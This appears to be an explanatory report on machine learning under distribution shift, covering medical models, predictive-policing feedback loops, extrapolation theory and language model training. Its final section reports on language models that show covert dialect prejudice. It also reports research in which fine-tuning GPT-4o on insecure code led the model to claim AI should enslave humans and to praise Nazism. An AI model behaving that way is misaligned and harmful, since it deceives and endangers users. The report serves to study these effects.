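In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that averages have concealed many such reversals. They trained 1,800 models to detect abnormalities in chest X-rays from four collections and tested them on a fifth. Across all the new X-rays, the models' accuracy had a correlation of 0.86 with their accuracy on familiar ones. They then searched the new X-rays for a subset that made this correlation as low as possible. On a subset of 55,000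 of the 71,433 X-rays, or 77%, it was −0.60. The strong positive correlation for the whole set came from mixing these X-rays with the others.

A search through many images will usually find some subset with a negative correlation, so Salaudeen and colleagues chose the subset with one group of models and measured the correlation with another. Random subsets kept the positive correlation, and subsets of the most difficult images showed almost none. In the chest X-rays, models with better overall performance did worse on patients with conditions of the membrane around the lungs. In a set of drawings, only about 6% of images showed a clear reversal. A negative correlation is a tendency, so the ranking of models need not be fully reversed. The university's own article, *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* (MIT EECS), makes a stronger claim, quoting one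 of the researchers as saying that the best model on average "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data".

### The Epic sepsis model

One example of the consequences in a working hospital is a commercial model that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic Systems, which makes medical records software, supplied the model. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong and colleagues, University of Michigan, 2021) covered 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of which involved sepsis.

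Given one stay with sepsis and one without, the model scored the sepsis case higher 63% of the time. Epic had reported figures of 76% to 83%. At the alert level the study examined, the model raised alerts in 6,971 stays, of which only 843 (12%) involved sepsis. It missed two-thirds of all sepsis cases.

The rarity of sepsis explains part of the last figure. If half of all stays had involved sepsis, about 66% of alerts would have been correct at the same sensitivity and specificity. But label shift can't explain the drop in ranking, because the ranking measure always compares one patient with sepsis and one without. Differences in patients, treatment or record-keeping could explain that drop, and so could differences in the test. The Michigan team used its own definition of sepsis and counted only scores from before sepsis began. Epic has since revised the model, so these figures don't apply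 to the current version.

### Large pretrained models

Most of these measurements concern models much smaller than those now in wide use. Developers today usually start with a model already trained on an enormous collection of web data, then fine-tune it, or train it further, on a smaller set of examples for the task. In 2021, Miller and colleagues found that pretraining on ImageNet raised accuracy both before and after the shift, but its effect on robustness was mixed. The pretrained models stayed on the same line as the others for satellite images but followed a different one for photographs from wildlife cameras, perhaps because ImageNet shows animals from more angles than the cameras in the training set.

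In D'Amour and colleagues' experiments, image models pretrained on far larger collections outperformed the others by more on objects in unusual positions than on ordinary photographs. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training* (2022), Fang and colleagues tested five possible explanations for why CLIP, a model trained on images and captions from the web, is robust to distribution shift. These included the size of the training set and the use of captions. The diversity of the training data was the main cause, and the other factors contributed little or nothing.

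By 2025, web-scale pretraining had dramatically improved results on tests with unfamiliar kinds of image, according to *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (Teterwak, Saito and colleagues, 2025). Some of that improvement may come from making the test cases less new to the model. The researchers separated the test images that the pretrained model already matched well with their class names from those it matched poorly. Recent methods did very well on the first group, but every method evaluated struggled on the second.

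Broader training data helps developers because inputs that the model has effectively seen before are no longer a risk, but it makes the remaining risk harder to locate. Zhao points out that the training mixture is usually opaque, so it is hard to know which new situations it covers, and a model may look robust because the benchmark resembles its training data. In Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, Salaudeen disputes the assumption that training on very large datasets guarantees accuracy in use. His experiments support caution, but they used image networks of moderate size and language models no newer than GPT-2 (2019), so they do not show how often the largest current models have the same reversals.

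### Shifts that the rule causes

Acting on a rule's predictions can also change the new cases. Dive into Deep Learning describes a hypothetical lender whose data show that applicants in Oxford shoes repay their loans more often than applicants in trainers. If the lender approves everyone in Oxfords, applicants will soon learn to wear them. The shoes will then no longer predict repayment, because changing shoes doesn't make anyone better able to repay.

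In policing, the rule can instead create data that seem to confirm it. Ensign and colleagues analysed this in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, published in 2018. The loop has four steps:

1. A program forecasts where crime will occur from records of past crime.
2. The police send more patrols to the places with the highest forecasts.
3. Patrols discover crime only in the places they visit.
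4. Those discoveries enter the records, and the program learns from them.

Suppose a city has two neighbourhoods, and a patrol is equally likely to find a crime in either. If 60% of past records come from neighbourhood A and patrols follow the records, A gets 60% of patrols and, on average, 60% of new records. The forecast appears correct, and no one could tell from the records that the two places have equal crime.

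A small real difference in crime between two areas can grow in the records. Suppose a patrol finds a crime on 60% of visits to A and 50% of visits to B. Patrols start evenly divided, and each month the program retrains on the previous month's records and assigns patrols in proportion to them. The ratio of records in A to records in B is the ratio of patrols multiplied by 60/50, so it grows by a factor of 1.2 every month.

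| Month | Share of patrols sent to A |
|---|---|
| Start | 50% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 6 | 75% |
| 12 | 90% |
| 24 | 99% |

If patrols were evenly divided, A would account for only 55% of discoveries. Ensign and colleagues modelled the process as an urn of coloured balls, where each draw determines where the next patrol goes and each discovery adds a ball. They proved that the neighbourhood with more crime eventually gets almost all the patrols. When old records stay in the data, each new one counts for less, so the drift is much slower than in the table.

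Their remedy is to give less weight to a discovery when patrols were likely to be there anyway. In the example, dividing each neighbourhood's discoveries by its share of patrols gives 60 to 50 every month, however the patrols were divided. This is a form of importance weighting and has the same limitation, because a neighbourhood that gets no patrols produces no discoveries to weight. In the model, crimes that residents report weaken the loop but do not remove it. The results come from a theoretical model and simulations, so they show how the loop can arise, not how strong it is in any particular city.

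Perdomo and colleagues gave the general problem a name in *Performative Prediction*, published in 2020. A prediction is performative if it influences the outcome that it is meant to predict. The distribution then depends on the rule in use. If D(f) is the distribution that arises when people act on rule f, the quantity to minimise is the performative risk:

expected loss of f on cases drawn from D(f)

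Here, changing the rule changes both the predictions and the cases, whereas the ordinary definition of true risk uses the same distribution of cases for every rule.

A common response is to keep retraining on the latest data. Suppose drivers avoid a road when an app forecasts a slow journey, so the journey takes 60 − 0.5 × forecast minutes. A forecast of 60 minutes leads to a journey of 30. Retraining changes the forecast to 30, which leads to a journey of 45, and further rounds of retraining give journeys of 37.5 and about 41. The forecasts settle at 40, which is correct once drivers have reacted to it. If drivers reacted more strongly and the journey took 100 − 1.5 × forecast minutes, a forecast of 40 would again be correct, but retraining would not reach it. Starting from 42, the forecasts would go to 37, 44.5, about 33 and about 50, moving further from 40 each time. Perdomo and colleagues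 proved that retraining settles if the loss function is well behaved enough and the distribution responds weakly enough to the rule.

A rule is performatively stable if it is the best rule for the data it produces, so that retraining leaves it unchanged. A stable rule can still be a bad one. If the police send every patrol to B, they discover crime only in B, and the forecast that all recorded crime will be in B is exactly right. A forecast that it will all be in A would be just as accurate if every patrol went there instead.

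## Extrapolation beyond the range of the examples

Importance weights fail when a kind of input never appears in the training data, but the rule still returns a prediction for it. If the courier's longest delivery so far was 4 kilometres, the rule gives a time for a delivery of 10 kilometres just as it does for one of 3, and nothing in the output distinguishes the two. Prediction among the examples is interpolation, and prediction beyond them is extrapolation. (This is a different use of the word from a rule that "interpolates" its training labels by fitting every one exactly.)

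### Outside the hull or outside the support

Researchers define the range of the examples in two ways. One definition uses the convex hull of the training points, the smallest region without dents that contains them all. With one input variable, such as distance, the hull runs from the smallest training value to the largest. With two, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. The other definition uses the support, the region of inputs that the training distribution can produce.

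The definitions can disagree in both directions. Suppose every training input lies on a circle. The hull is then a polygon with its corners on the circle, so a new input from the circle almost always falls outside the hull but inside the support. The centre is inside the hull, but the distribution never produces it, so it is outside the support. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) gives a two-dimensional example in which every sampled point lies outside the hull of the others.

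With many inputs, most new cases require extrapolation. Suppose the courier has 999 past deliveries and records several unrelated features of each. For any one feature, the chance that a new delivery has the highest or lowest value yet is 2 in 1,000. The chance that the new delivery falls within the earlier range on every feature is 99.8% with one feature, 82% with 100 and 14% with 1,000. Falling inside the hull is a stricter condition, because a point inside it must also fall within the earlier range of every weighted sum of the features.

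Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue that with more than about 100 dimensions, new points almost never fall inside the hull. They cite a theorem about points spread evenly through a ball. As the number of dimensions d grows, a new point is almost certain to lie outside the hull unless the number of training points exceeds about

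2^(d/2) / d

For d = 100, that is about 11 trillion points. They also tested real images, using randomly chosen features from inside a pretrained image network. With 10 features, 90% of ImageNet test images lay in the hull of the million training images. The share fell to 26% with 20 features and 1% with 30.

Image networks classify most such pictures correctly, so lying outside the hull can't be what makes a case hard. Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replied that the activity inside a trained network occupies a space of few dimensions, and that most test points lie in the hull there. Bonnasse-Gahot disagrees about where to measure the hull, but also concludes that hull membership does not seem to be the relevant criterion.

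The support of the training distribution is a better boundary, because the guarantees of learning theory stop there. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) defines extrapolation as prediction on inputs outside the support, and this report uses the word that way from here on. However, nobody observes the support directly, only a sample from it. For a language model that proves new theorems, it is hard even to say which inputs lie outside the support.

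### Four rules for the same four deliveries

Suppose the courier's records contain deliveries of 1, 2, 3 and 4 kilometres, which took 4, 5, 9 and 10 minutes. Four methods fit these records:

- The best straight line is minutes = 1.5 + 2.2 × kilometres.
- The cubic polynomial through all four points is −x³ + 7.5x² − 14.5x + 12, where x is the distance.
- A decision tree with one test predicts 4.5 minutes below 2.5 kilometres and 9.5 minutes above.
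- The nearest-neighbour rule repeats the time of the most similar delivery.

| Rule | Average squared loss on the records | Prediction at 3.2 km | At 5 km | At 10 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 0.45 | 8.5 | 12.5 | 23.5 |
| Cubic polynomial | 0 | 9.6 | 2 | −383 |
| Decision tree | 0.25 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0 | 9 | 10 | 10 |

Inside the range, the predictions differ by about a minute. At 10 kilometres, the polynomial predicts that the parcel will arrive more than six hours before it leaves, while the nearest-neighbour rule predicts 10 minutes, even though both fit the records perfectly. The records are the same in every row, so the differences come entirely from the method. Beyond the range, the line keeps its slope, the term −x³ comes to dominate the polynomial, and the tree and nearest-neighbour rule stay flat. More deliveries of 1 to 4 kilometres would improve the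 predictions in that range, but beyond it the tree would still be flat and the line straight.

A polynomial can also be the best choice. *Extrapolation across Phase Transitions with Polynomial and Kernel Regression* (Wei, Zampetakis and Sous, 2026) describes attempts to predict how a physical system behaves after a sudden change of state, using data only from before the change. In one example, a magnet's energy has a single minimum at zero magnetisation when the temperature is above a critical value, and two separate minima when it is below. Polynomials fitted to data from the hotter side reproduced the two minima, while neural networks fitted to the same data did not.

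Polynomials recovered the unseen state in each of five such systems, as did kernel methods, which predict from similarity to the training examples. A standard network had the lowest prediction error only once, for the temperature of a fluid heated from below. Polynomials suit these problems because, according to physical theory, the energy near such a transition is close to a low-degree polynomial, whereas the courier has no comparable reason to expect a cubic.

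### ReLU networks continue in straight lines

Many neural networks use a unit called ReLU, which outputs zero when its input is negative and otherwise passes the input on unchanged. Such a network computes a function made of straight pieces joined at bends, and beyond the last bend the function continues in a straight line. Suppose a network fits y = x² at x = 0, 1, 2 and 3 with one straight piece between each pair of neighbouring points. The last piece rises from 4 to 9, a slope of 5, and continues at that slope beyond x = 3. At x = 10, the network predicts 9 + 5 × 7 = 44, but the right answer is 100.

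The number of bends is finite, so every ReLU network becomes straight eventually. Xu and colleagues prove that it happens soon. Start at the origin and travel a distance t in any direction v. As t grows, a further step of length h changes the prediction f by an amount that approaches a fixed multiple of h:

f((t + h)v) − f(tv) → β × h

The slope β depends on the direction and the training data. The prediction's slope is within ε of β once the distance t is of the order of 1/ε, so halving the remaining difference takes about twice the distance. The proof covers two-layer networks trained with squared loss, in the idealised case where the network is infinitely wide and gradient descent takes infinitely small steps. In experiments with ordinary networks of various depths and widths, straight lines explained more than 99% of the variation in predictions outside the training range.

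A ReLU network can therefore extrapolate well only if the true relationship is nearly straight in every direction from the origin. The networks failed to extrapolate squares, cosines and square roots. For linear relationships, Xu and colleagues prove that the network converges to the true function everywhere as examples accumulate, provided that the training inputs are drawn from a range containing a connected region that reaches in every direction from the origin. Errors were much larger when some training inputs took only negative values or one input was constant. A linear formula with a few weights would not need such varied data, but a network's output can bend wherever the examples don't constrain it. The condition also fails when some combinations of features never occur, as in a collection of photographs where camels appear only in deserts.

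More data from the same range does not fix extrapolation. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, fitted x² with small ReLU networks whose 12 units allowed at most 12 bends. Going from 5 training points to 150 cut the error inside the range by a factor of about eight. The number of bends rose only from 10 to 12, so most of the gain came from placing them better. Outside the range, the fitted function was still straight, so it could not follow the curve of x².

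The theorem applies only to ReLU. Xu and colleagues found that networks with other units extrapolate well when the unit's shape resembles the true function. However, the shape of a single unit is not always a reliable guide to how a network of them extrapolates. Rocha and colleagues found that the predictions of a network of GELU units diverged on both sides, even though a single GELU unit flattens toward zero on one side and approaches a sloping line on the other.

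### Unfamiliar images and the drift to a constant

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found a different pattern in networks that take images or text. As inputs became less like the training data, predictions moved towards a constant, usually close to the best prediction one could make without seeing the input. That constant is the average label in the training data for squared loss, and the share of each class in that data for log loss.

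The researchers tested this on eight datasets, with three kinds of loss and several network designs. The unfamiliar inputs included blurred faces, drawings in place of photographs, skin images from another country and product reviews by other customers. To measure how unfamiliar each test set was, the researchers trained a small classifier to distinguish it from the training data. The easier the two were to distinguish, the closer the networks' predictions were to the constant.

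The explanation concerns what happens between the layers of a network. Each layer multiplies its input by weights and adds constants. After training, the weights respond strongly to a narrow set of patterns that are common in the training data. An unfamiliar input matches these patterns less well, so the values it produces shrink from layer to layer, and the added constants make up more of the result. For example, suppose the last step of a network that estimates age is

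age = 40 + 3 × signal

where familiar faces give signals between −10 and 10. If a badly blurred face gives a signal near zero, the estimate is about 40, whoever is in the picture. Kang and colleagues checked each part of this account in trained networks and proved a version of it for a simplified kind.

They also report exceptions. When they altered images of digits specifically to fool the network, the internal values grew and the predictions moved away from the constant. Random bright and dark specks on faces had the same effect, and the estimated ages rose. The researchers suspect, but did not confirm, that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. An unfamiliar input can thus contain a lot of whatever pattern the network responds to.

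Where a network's outputs drift towards a constant on unfamiliar inputs, developers can use the drift to make a system more cautious. Suppose a program earns 1 point for a correct class, loses 4 for a wrong one and gets 0 for declining to answer. With ten equally common classes, the average reward for naming any given class is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5. If a network learns to predict these rewards, its predictions will drift towards −3.5 for every class and 0 for declining, so it will decline more often as images become less like its training examples. In the experiments, an ordinary classifier almost never declined, because its outputs drifted towards a constant mixture of classes.

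### How far the two findings conflict

Xu and colleagues' finding implies that predictions can grow without limit, while Kang and colleagues' finding implies that they settle toward a constant. The two findings mostly concern different ways of leaving the training data. Xu and colleagues follow a straight line from the origin, which for a photograph would mean multiplying every pixel value by an ever larger number. Kang and colleagues blur, rotate or replace photographs, which keeps the pixel values roughly as large as before. Xu and colleagues' theorem also allows constant predictions, because a constant is a straight line with a slope of zero.

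*Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) partly reconciles these findings. Its analysis suggests that when a very wide ReLU network has a very large number of inputs, its predictions change little until the input values become large. Most unfamiliar inputs may lie within this range, with the straight-line growth starting beyond it. But there are exceptions, so a developer can't count on the drift, and Kang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet say exactly when it will occur.

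The network's design also affects how it extrapolates. Layer normalisation is a common step that rescales the values in a layer to a standard average and spread. Ziomek and colleagues prove that in infinitely wide networks, one such step is enough to keep the average prediction over random starting weights within a fixed limit, however extreme the input. Without it, that average has no such limit for some training sets.

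They tested the practical effect by training models on measurements of proteins with a small surface area, then predicting a structural property of larger ones. On small proteins, every method explained about 60% of the variation. On large ones, networks with layer normalisation explained 50%, an ordinary network 31%, and XGBoost, a popular method that adds up many decision trees, 27%. A bounded prediction can still be wrong, and a network that levels off will miss a trend that continues beyond the training examples.

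### One sine curve, two encodings

In *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026), Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues trained two identical networks on the function sin(x) between −π and π, then tested them between π and 3π. One network received x as its input, and the other received the pair (sin x, cos x). Both had an average error of 0.3% within the training range. Outside it, the error was still 0.3% for the network given the pair, but 155.9% for the network given x. These percentages compare the average error with the average size of the true values, so predicting zero everywhere would give an error of 100%.

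The pair (sin x, cos x) gives the position of a point on a circle. Adding 2π to x returns to the same point, so every test input has the same encoding as a training input. The encoding turns extrapolation into interpolation, but only because whoever chose it already knew that the function repeats. In this example, the encoding also includes the answer as one of the network's inputs.

Pretraining can provide a similar hint. Given plain values of the sine curve, TimesFM, a forecasting model pretrained on other data, continued the curve with an error of 8.9%. When Aguilar and colleagues instead gave it values from a polynomial that looks almost the same between −π and π, it still forecast a sine wave, with an error of 99.8%.

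A test on real planets is more informative, since the encoding did not contain the answer. Kepler's third law states that a planet's orbital period is proportional to its distance from the star raised to the power 1.5, divided by the square root of the star's mass. This relationship is linear on a logarithmic scale. The researchers trained on 1,881 planets that orbit their stars at less than half the Earth's distance from the Sun, then predicted the periods of 481 planets further out.

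| Inputs | Rule | Error on near planets | Error on far planets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance and mass | Neural network | 6.9% | 79.0% |
| Logarithms of distance and mass | Neural network | 4.4% | 60.9% |
| Logarithms of distance and mass | Linear | 4.2% | 3.8% |

The linear rule recovered exponents of 1.493 and −0.493, close to Kepler's 1.5 and −0.5. The network given the same logarithms did nearly as well on the near planets but failed on the far ones, so a good encoding also needs a family of rules that suits it.

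A slightly wrong encoding can also go unnoticed. In another experiment with repeating functions, Aguilar and colleagues gave a network waves whose frequency was 10% too low. Within the training range, its error was 0.004, compared with 0.008 at the correct frequency. Outside the range, its error rose to 0.258, while the error at the correct frequency stayed at 0.008. Encoding only some of the inputs correctly was worse than encoding none.

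### Why data from inside the window cannot settle the matter

The polynomial that TimesFM mistook for a sine wave is

x − x³/6 + x⁵/120 − x⁷/5,040 + x⁹/362,880

The ninth-degree Taylor polynomial of sin(x) around zero stays within 0.007 of sin(x) between −π and π. Anyone with slightly noisy measurements from this range would struggle to tell which of the two functions produced them. At 3π, however, the polynomial is about 796, while the sine is zero.

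Aguilar and colleagues make this exact. Suppose one of two functions produced n labels, each with random noise of standard deviation σ, and let ε be the typical (root mean square) difference between the functions within the window. Someone uses the data to decide which function it was. For at least one of the two, the chance of deciding correctly is no more than

Φ( √n × ε / (2σ) )

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The proof has three steps:

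1. The lower of the two chances of success can't exceed their average, so it is enough to limit the average.
2. Once the inputs are fixed, each function predicts a particular list of labels, and noise scatters the recorded labels around one of the lists. The best possible method picks the closer list. If S is the distance between the lists, this method is right with probability Φ(S / 2σ).
3. The square of S is the sum of the squared differences at the n inputs, which averages n × ε². Because Φ flattens out as S² grows, variation in S can only lower the average chance of success, which gives the formula.

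With ε = 0.01 and σ = 0.5, the limit is 54% for 100 examples, 84% for 10,000, and effectively 100% for a million. Enough data can therefore separate two known functions that differ at all within the window. But if they agree exactly there, ε is zero, and the limit is 50% for any amount of data. Such a pair can be made from any function by adding a term that is zero up to the edge of the window and rises beyond it. Held-out examples from the window can't distinguish the two functions either. This argument requires only two functions, whereas the no-free-lunch theorem considers every possible labelling.

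The network failed in the sine experiment because its inductive bias did not favour repeating functions, and the training loss did not penalise it for that. The formula does not explain this failure, because the experiment had no noise. In principle, the data were good enough to rule out the polynomial.

A few examples from just beyond the training window can help a developer choose among candidate models. In 300 trials, Aguilar and colleagues chose among four encodings for the sine problem. They picked the right one 81.3% of the time when they used ordinary validation, on held-out examples from inside the window, and every time when they validated on a narrow strip just outside it. A developer can do something similar by holding out the most extreme examples instead of a random sample. This method can't reveal a change that begins beyond the held-out examples, and it works only if one of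 the candidates is right.

### Where stable extrapolation is provable

Guarantees outside the range of the examples require an assumption that rules out functions that fit the examples but behave differently beyond them. One such assumption is that the function is analytic, meaning that near every point a power series represents it exactly. An analytic function can't be zero across an interval and then start to rise. In theory, its values on any interval determine the rest, but measurement errors limit how far this can be used.

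Demanet and Townsend (2016), in *Stable Extrapolation of Analytic Functions*, worked out the limit for one input. They assume evenly spaced measurements between −1 and 1, each wrong by at most ε. Write

z(x) = x + √(x² − 1)

which is 1 at the edge of the range and grows beyond it. Let ρ measure how far the function stays well behaved when x may be a complex number. The error at x is then roughly proportional to

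ε to the power 1 − log z(x) / log ρ

At the edge the power is 1, so the error is about as large as the measurement error. The power falls to zero where z(x) = ρ, and beyond that point there is no guarantee. For the function 1/(1 + x²), ρ is about 2.41 and the guarantee ends at x = 1.41. The table gives this power of ε for two levels of precision. The full bound is larger because it includes other factors.

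| x | Measurements accurate to 0.000001 | Measurements accurate to 0.000000001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.001 | 0.00003 |
| 1.2 | 0.017 | 0.002 |
| 1.3 | 0.14 | 0.05 |

At 1.3, making the measurements a thousand times more precise reduces the error only to about a third. Demanet and Townsend achieve this accuracy with a polynomial of much lower degree than the number of measurements, which avoids the wild swings of the courier's cubic. They also prove that no other method can do substantially better. Some function stays within ε of zero throughout the range, so nobody could tell it from zero using the measurements, yet beyond the range it grows at the rate in the formula.

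In September 2026, Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang (2026), in *Into the Danger Zone*, extended such guarantees to functions with many inputs, even infinitely many. The training inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the test inputs may lie anywhere between −ω and ω. The function must be analytic in a strong sense, and if there are infinitely many inputs, it must be smoother and smoother in the later ones. Let B be a number that is larger for smoother functions. The guarantee holds if, for some p between 0 and 1 that is compatible with the function's smoothness,

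z(ω)^(2/p − 1) − 1 < B

Apart from measurement error and logarithmic factors, the error with m examples then shrinks at least as fast as m^(1 − 1/p). Predicting further beyond the training range means accepting slower improvement. If B = 7 and p = 1/2, for example, the test inputs can extend up to 25% beyond the training range, and the error shrinks like 1/m. With p = 2/3, they can extend up to 59% beyond it, but the error shrinks only like 1/√m.

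Unlike the Ben-David bound, the guarantee of Adcock and colleagues has no penalty for the difference between training and test inputs. If there is no measurement error, the prediction error therefore approaches zero as training data grows, for any test distribution within the wider range. Their experiments included a formula for the weight of an aircraft wing and a model of fluid flow. Errors on shifted inputs kept falling with more training data, though more slowly than errors on familiar inputs.

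Their assumption is strong. Solutions of many equations in physics and engineering satisfy it, but there is no reason to expect that hiring decisions or hospital records do. The theorems for neural networks also concern networks specially constructed to imitate polynomials, which do no better than polynomials would.

Wei and colleagues measure the risk of extrapolating with a particular method by dividing its average squared error in the new region by its average squared error in the training region. If the difference between the true function and the fitted one belongs to a known family, such as polynomials of a given degree, they can calculate the largest possible value of this ratio without any labels from the new region. If the family is unrestricted, the maximum is infinite. In their five physical systems, both the maximum and the actual ratio grew as a power of the distance extrapolated.

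Rocha and colleagues take the stricter view that a model generalises outside its training distribution only if what it computes has the same structure as the process that produced the data. Kepler's law meets this condition, and a rule that meets it can predict at any distance. But Demanet and Townsend's polynomials only approximate the true function and are still accurate a short way beyond the data, so the claim is too strong for short extrapolations.

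Knowing the right family of rules can also make it clear which distant predictions the data determine. In one of Rocha and colleagues' experiments, the true function was a wave whose frequency changed with distance from the centre. Given the function's general form, the training data determined the answers to 56.3% of distant test questions. Groups of neural networks got those questions wrong with high confidence, while methods that base uncertainty on distance from the training data rated them the most uncertain.

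## Language models: what they take from their training text and examples

A language model is a neural network that estimates which word comes next in a text. The first and longest stage of its training is supervised learning in which each label is the next word in the text, so nobody has to prepare the labels separately. Developers then train the model further on example answers and on rewards.

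### Next-word prediction as supervised learning

A program first splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Every position in the text then becomes a training example. The input is everything before that position, and the label is the token that follows. The sentence "The parcel arrived late on Friday" gives five such examples, beginning with these three:

| Input | Label |
|---|---|
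| The | parcel |
| The parcel | arrived |
| The parcel arrived | late |

A collection of a trillion tokens therefore contains about a trillion labelled examples, though examples from the same page are far from independent.

The model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The loss is the log loss, −log of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The probability of a whole text is the product of these probabilities:

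P(text) = P(token 1) × P(token 2 | token 1) × P(token 3 | tokens 1 and 2) × …

The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, so the total loss on a text equals −log P(text). Lowering the loss means making the texts in the collection more probable.

Suppose that after "The nurse said that", the next word in the training text is "she" 80% of the time and "he" 20% of the time. A language model, like any rule trained on log loss, would get the lowest loss by giving "she" a probability of 0.8 and "he" a probability of 0.2, whatever the share of women among real nurses.

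What the model writes also depends on how a program chooses words from these probabilities. If it draws them at random according to their probabilities, the 80/20 split remains. If it always takes the most probable word, it refers to every nurse as "she", just as using the cut-off at 0.5 meant inviting all of group A and none of group B. A common setting called temperature allows results between these two. At a temperature of 0.5, the program squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1, which gives "she" 94%.

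Most long inputs occur only once in the training text, so the model can't look up what usually followed them. Its predictions for these inputs depend on its inductive bias, like those of any other learned rule.

A model that predicts web pages well isn't necessarily a good assistant. On a web page, an exam question may be followed by five more, and a good predictor would continue the list instead of answering. The article *Desired behaviors* quotes Ouyang and colleagues, who blamed unwanted behaviour on this difference between predicting internet text and following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

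### Example answers and rewards

Developers turn a text predictor into an assistant by fine-tuning it on requests paired with good answers. This is ordinary supervised learning, with the request as the input and the answer as the label. The loss usually covers only the answer's tokens, as in the experiments in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026). A few thousand examples can be enough, because the model starts with what it learned from predicting text.

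In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answer and a program gives that answer a reward, without using labels. For a math problem, the reward might be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. For open-ended requests, the reward often comes from a second model, called the reward model. Developers train it by supervised learning on people's choices between pairs of answers, and it can inherit those people's preferences.

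The difference shows in the direction of one training step:

- Supervised fine-tuning follows the slope of log P(the answer in the example).
- Basic reinforcement learning follows reward × the slope of log P(the model's own answer).

Suppose a model uses method A, which fails, in 98% of its attempts at a type of problem, and method B, which works, in the other 2%. Fine-tuning on textbook solutions that use A would make A even more common. Reinforcement learning would make B more common by rewarding the attempts that succeed, even though no person supplied B as an example. Its training data would also change as the model improved, because the current model generates the answers. But if the model never used B, it would never receive the reward.

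### Prejudice by dialect

Internet text contains a great deal of prejudice, and training a model to predict the next word does not filter it out. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) examined what happens to that prejudice when developers train a model further.

They adapted the matched guise method from sociolinguistics, in which people hear recordings in different dialects or languages and describe the speakers' character. In their version, a language model reads a tweet in African American English or one with the same meaning in standard American English, then names a trait of its author. The prompt does not mention race, so dialect acts as a proxy for it, as surnames did at St George's.

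As *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) summarises the results, the models gave comparatively positive descriptions when a prompt named African Americans, but negative ones when only the dialect suggested the author's race. The gap was especially wide in the more recent models that developers had trained with human feedback, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The later training had thus changed what the models wrote about race openly, while the associations with dialect remained. (Those models also differed from the older ones in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of feedback.)

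One plausible reason is that an insult to a named group is easy to notice, so the people who write and rate example answers remove it. A slightly worse character reference for someone who writes "he be working" looks unremarkable unless they see it beside the reference for someone who writes "he is usually working". Human feedback may even add to the problem. *Dialect vs Demographics* cites research in which reward models often scored texts in African American English lower than other texts, and were on average 4% less accurate on them. According to the same paper, the dialect makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of documents in major training collections, so models are trained on few examples of it.

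GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are old now, but later tests have found the same kind of prejudice. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) covers 19 models that answered yes-or-no questions about short texts, a task researchers and companies often use language models for. The texts were 15 personal introductions and 20 messages, each in two versions with the same content, one of which used documented features of the dialect, such as "ain't" and double negatives. The questions about the messages included whether they were toxic or angry. The models gave 144,402 answers in all.

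Since the two versions differ only in dialect, a consistent difference in the answers must come from the dialect. The number of text pairs matters more here than the number of answers. The test used only 35 pairs, which the researchers wrote themselves, so it is strong evidence about those texts but weaker evidence about how people actually write.

How a user asks the question also affects how much bias a model shows. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) compares ratings of single tweets with ratings of two equivalent tweets shown together. The bias was greater when the tweets were shown together. An employer who asks a model to choose between two applicants would be asking for a side-by-side comparison.

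### Insecure code and emergent misalignment

The training text contains prejudice based on dialect, but fine-tuning can also produce behaviour that appears nowhere in the fine-tuning examples. The best-known case is in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, *Nature*, January 2026).

The team fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with programming. Each answer consisted only of code with a security flaw, with no comment or warning. On new programming requests, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time.

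The model also changed in ways unrelated to programming. In reply to harmless questions, it asserted that AI should enslave humans, praised Nazi ideology or gave dangerous advice. On eight selected questions, another model rated 20% of its answers as misaligned, meaning harmful or hostile to human values. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. The rate was about 50% in the newer GPT-4.1, and the effect was nearly absent in weaker models. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment.

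They trained three other kinds of model for comparison, and none became misaligned in a similar way:

- One kind learned from secure code written for the same requests.
- Another learned to comply with harmful requests. It did comply with them, whereas the insecure-code models usually still refused.
- The third learned from the same insecure code, but now the user asked for code with security flaws, for example to teach a class.

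The code was the same in the last comparison, so the flaws alone can't explain the effect. Betley and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on the intent the examples imply. Someone who asks for help and gets dangerous code without warning has been harmed, while a teacher who asks for flawed code has been helped.

Fine-tuning on data other than code can also cause misalignment. The team instructed a model to be "evil and misaligned" and had it continue sequences of numbers, then removed the instruction and fine-tuned GPT-4o on the 14,927 sequences. Numbers such as 666 and 911 were common. GPT-4o became misaligned, most strongly when a question had a format similar to the number tasks. Sequences produced without the instruction had almost no effect. Other groups obtained misalignment rates of up to 40% by fine-tuning on bad medical, financial or sports advice.

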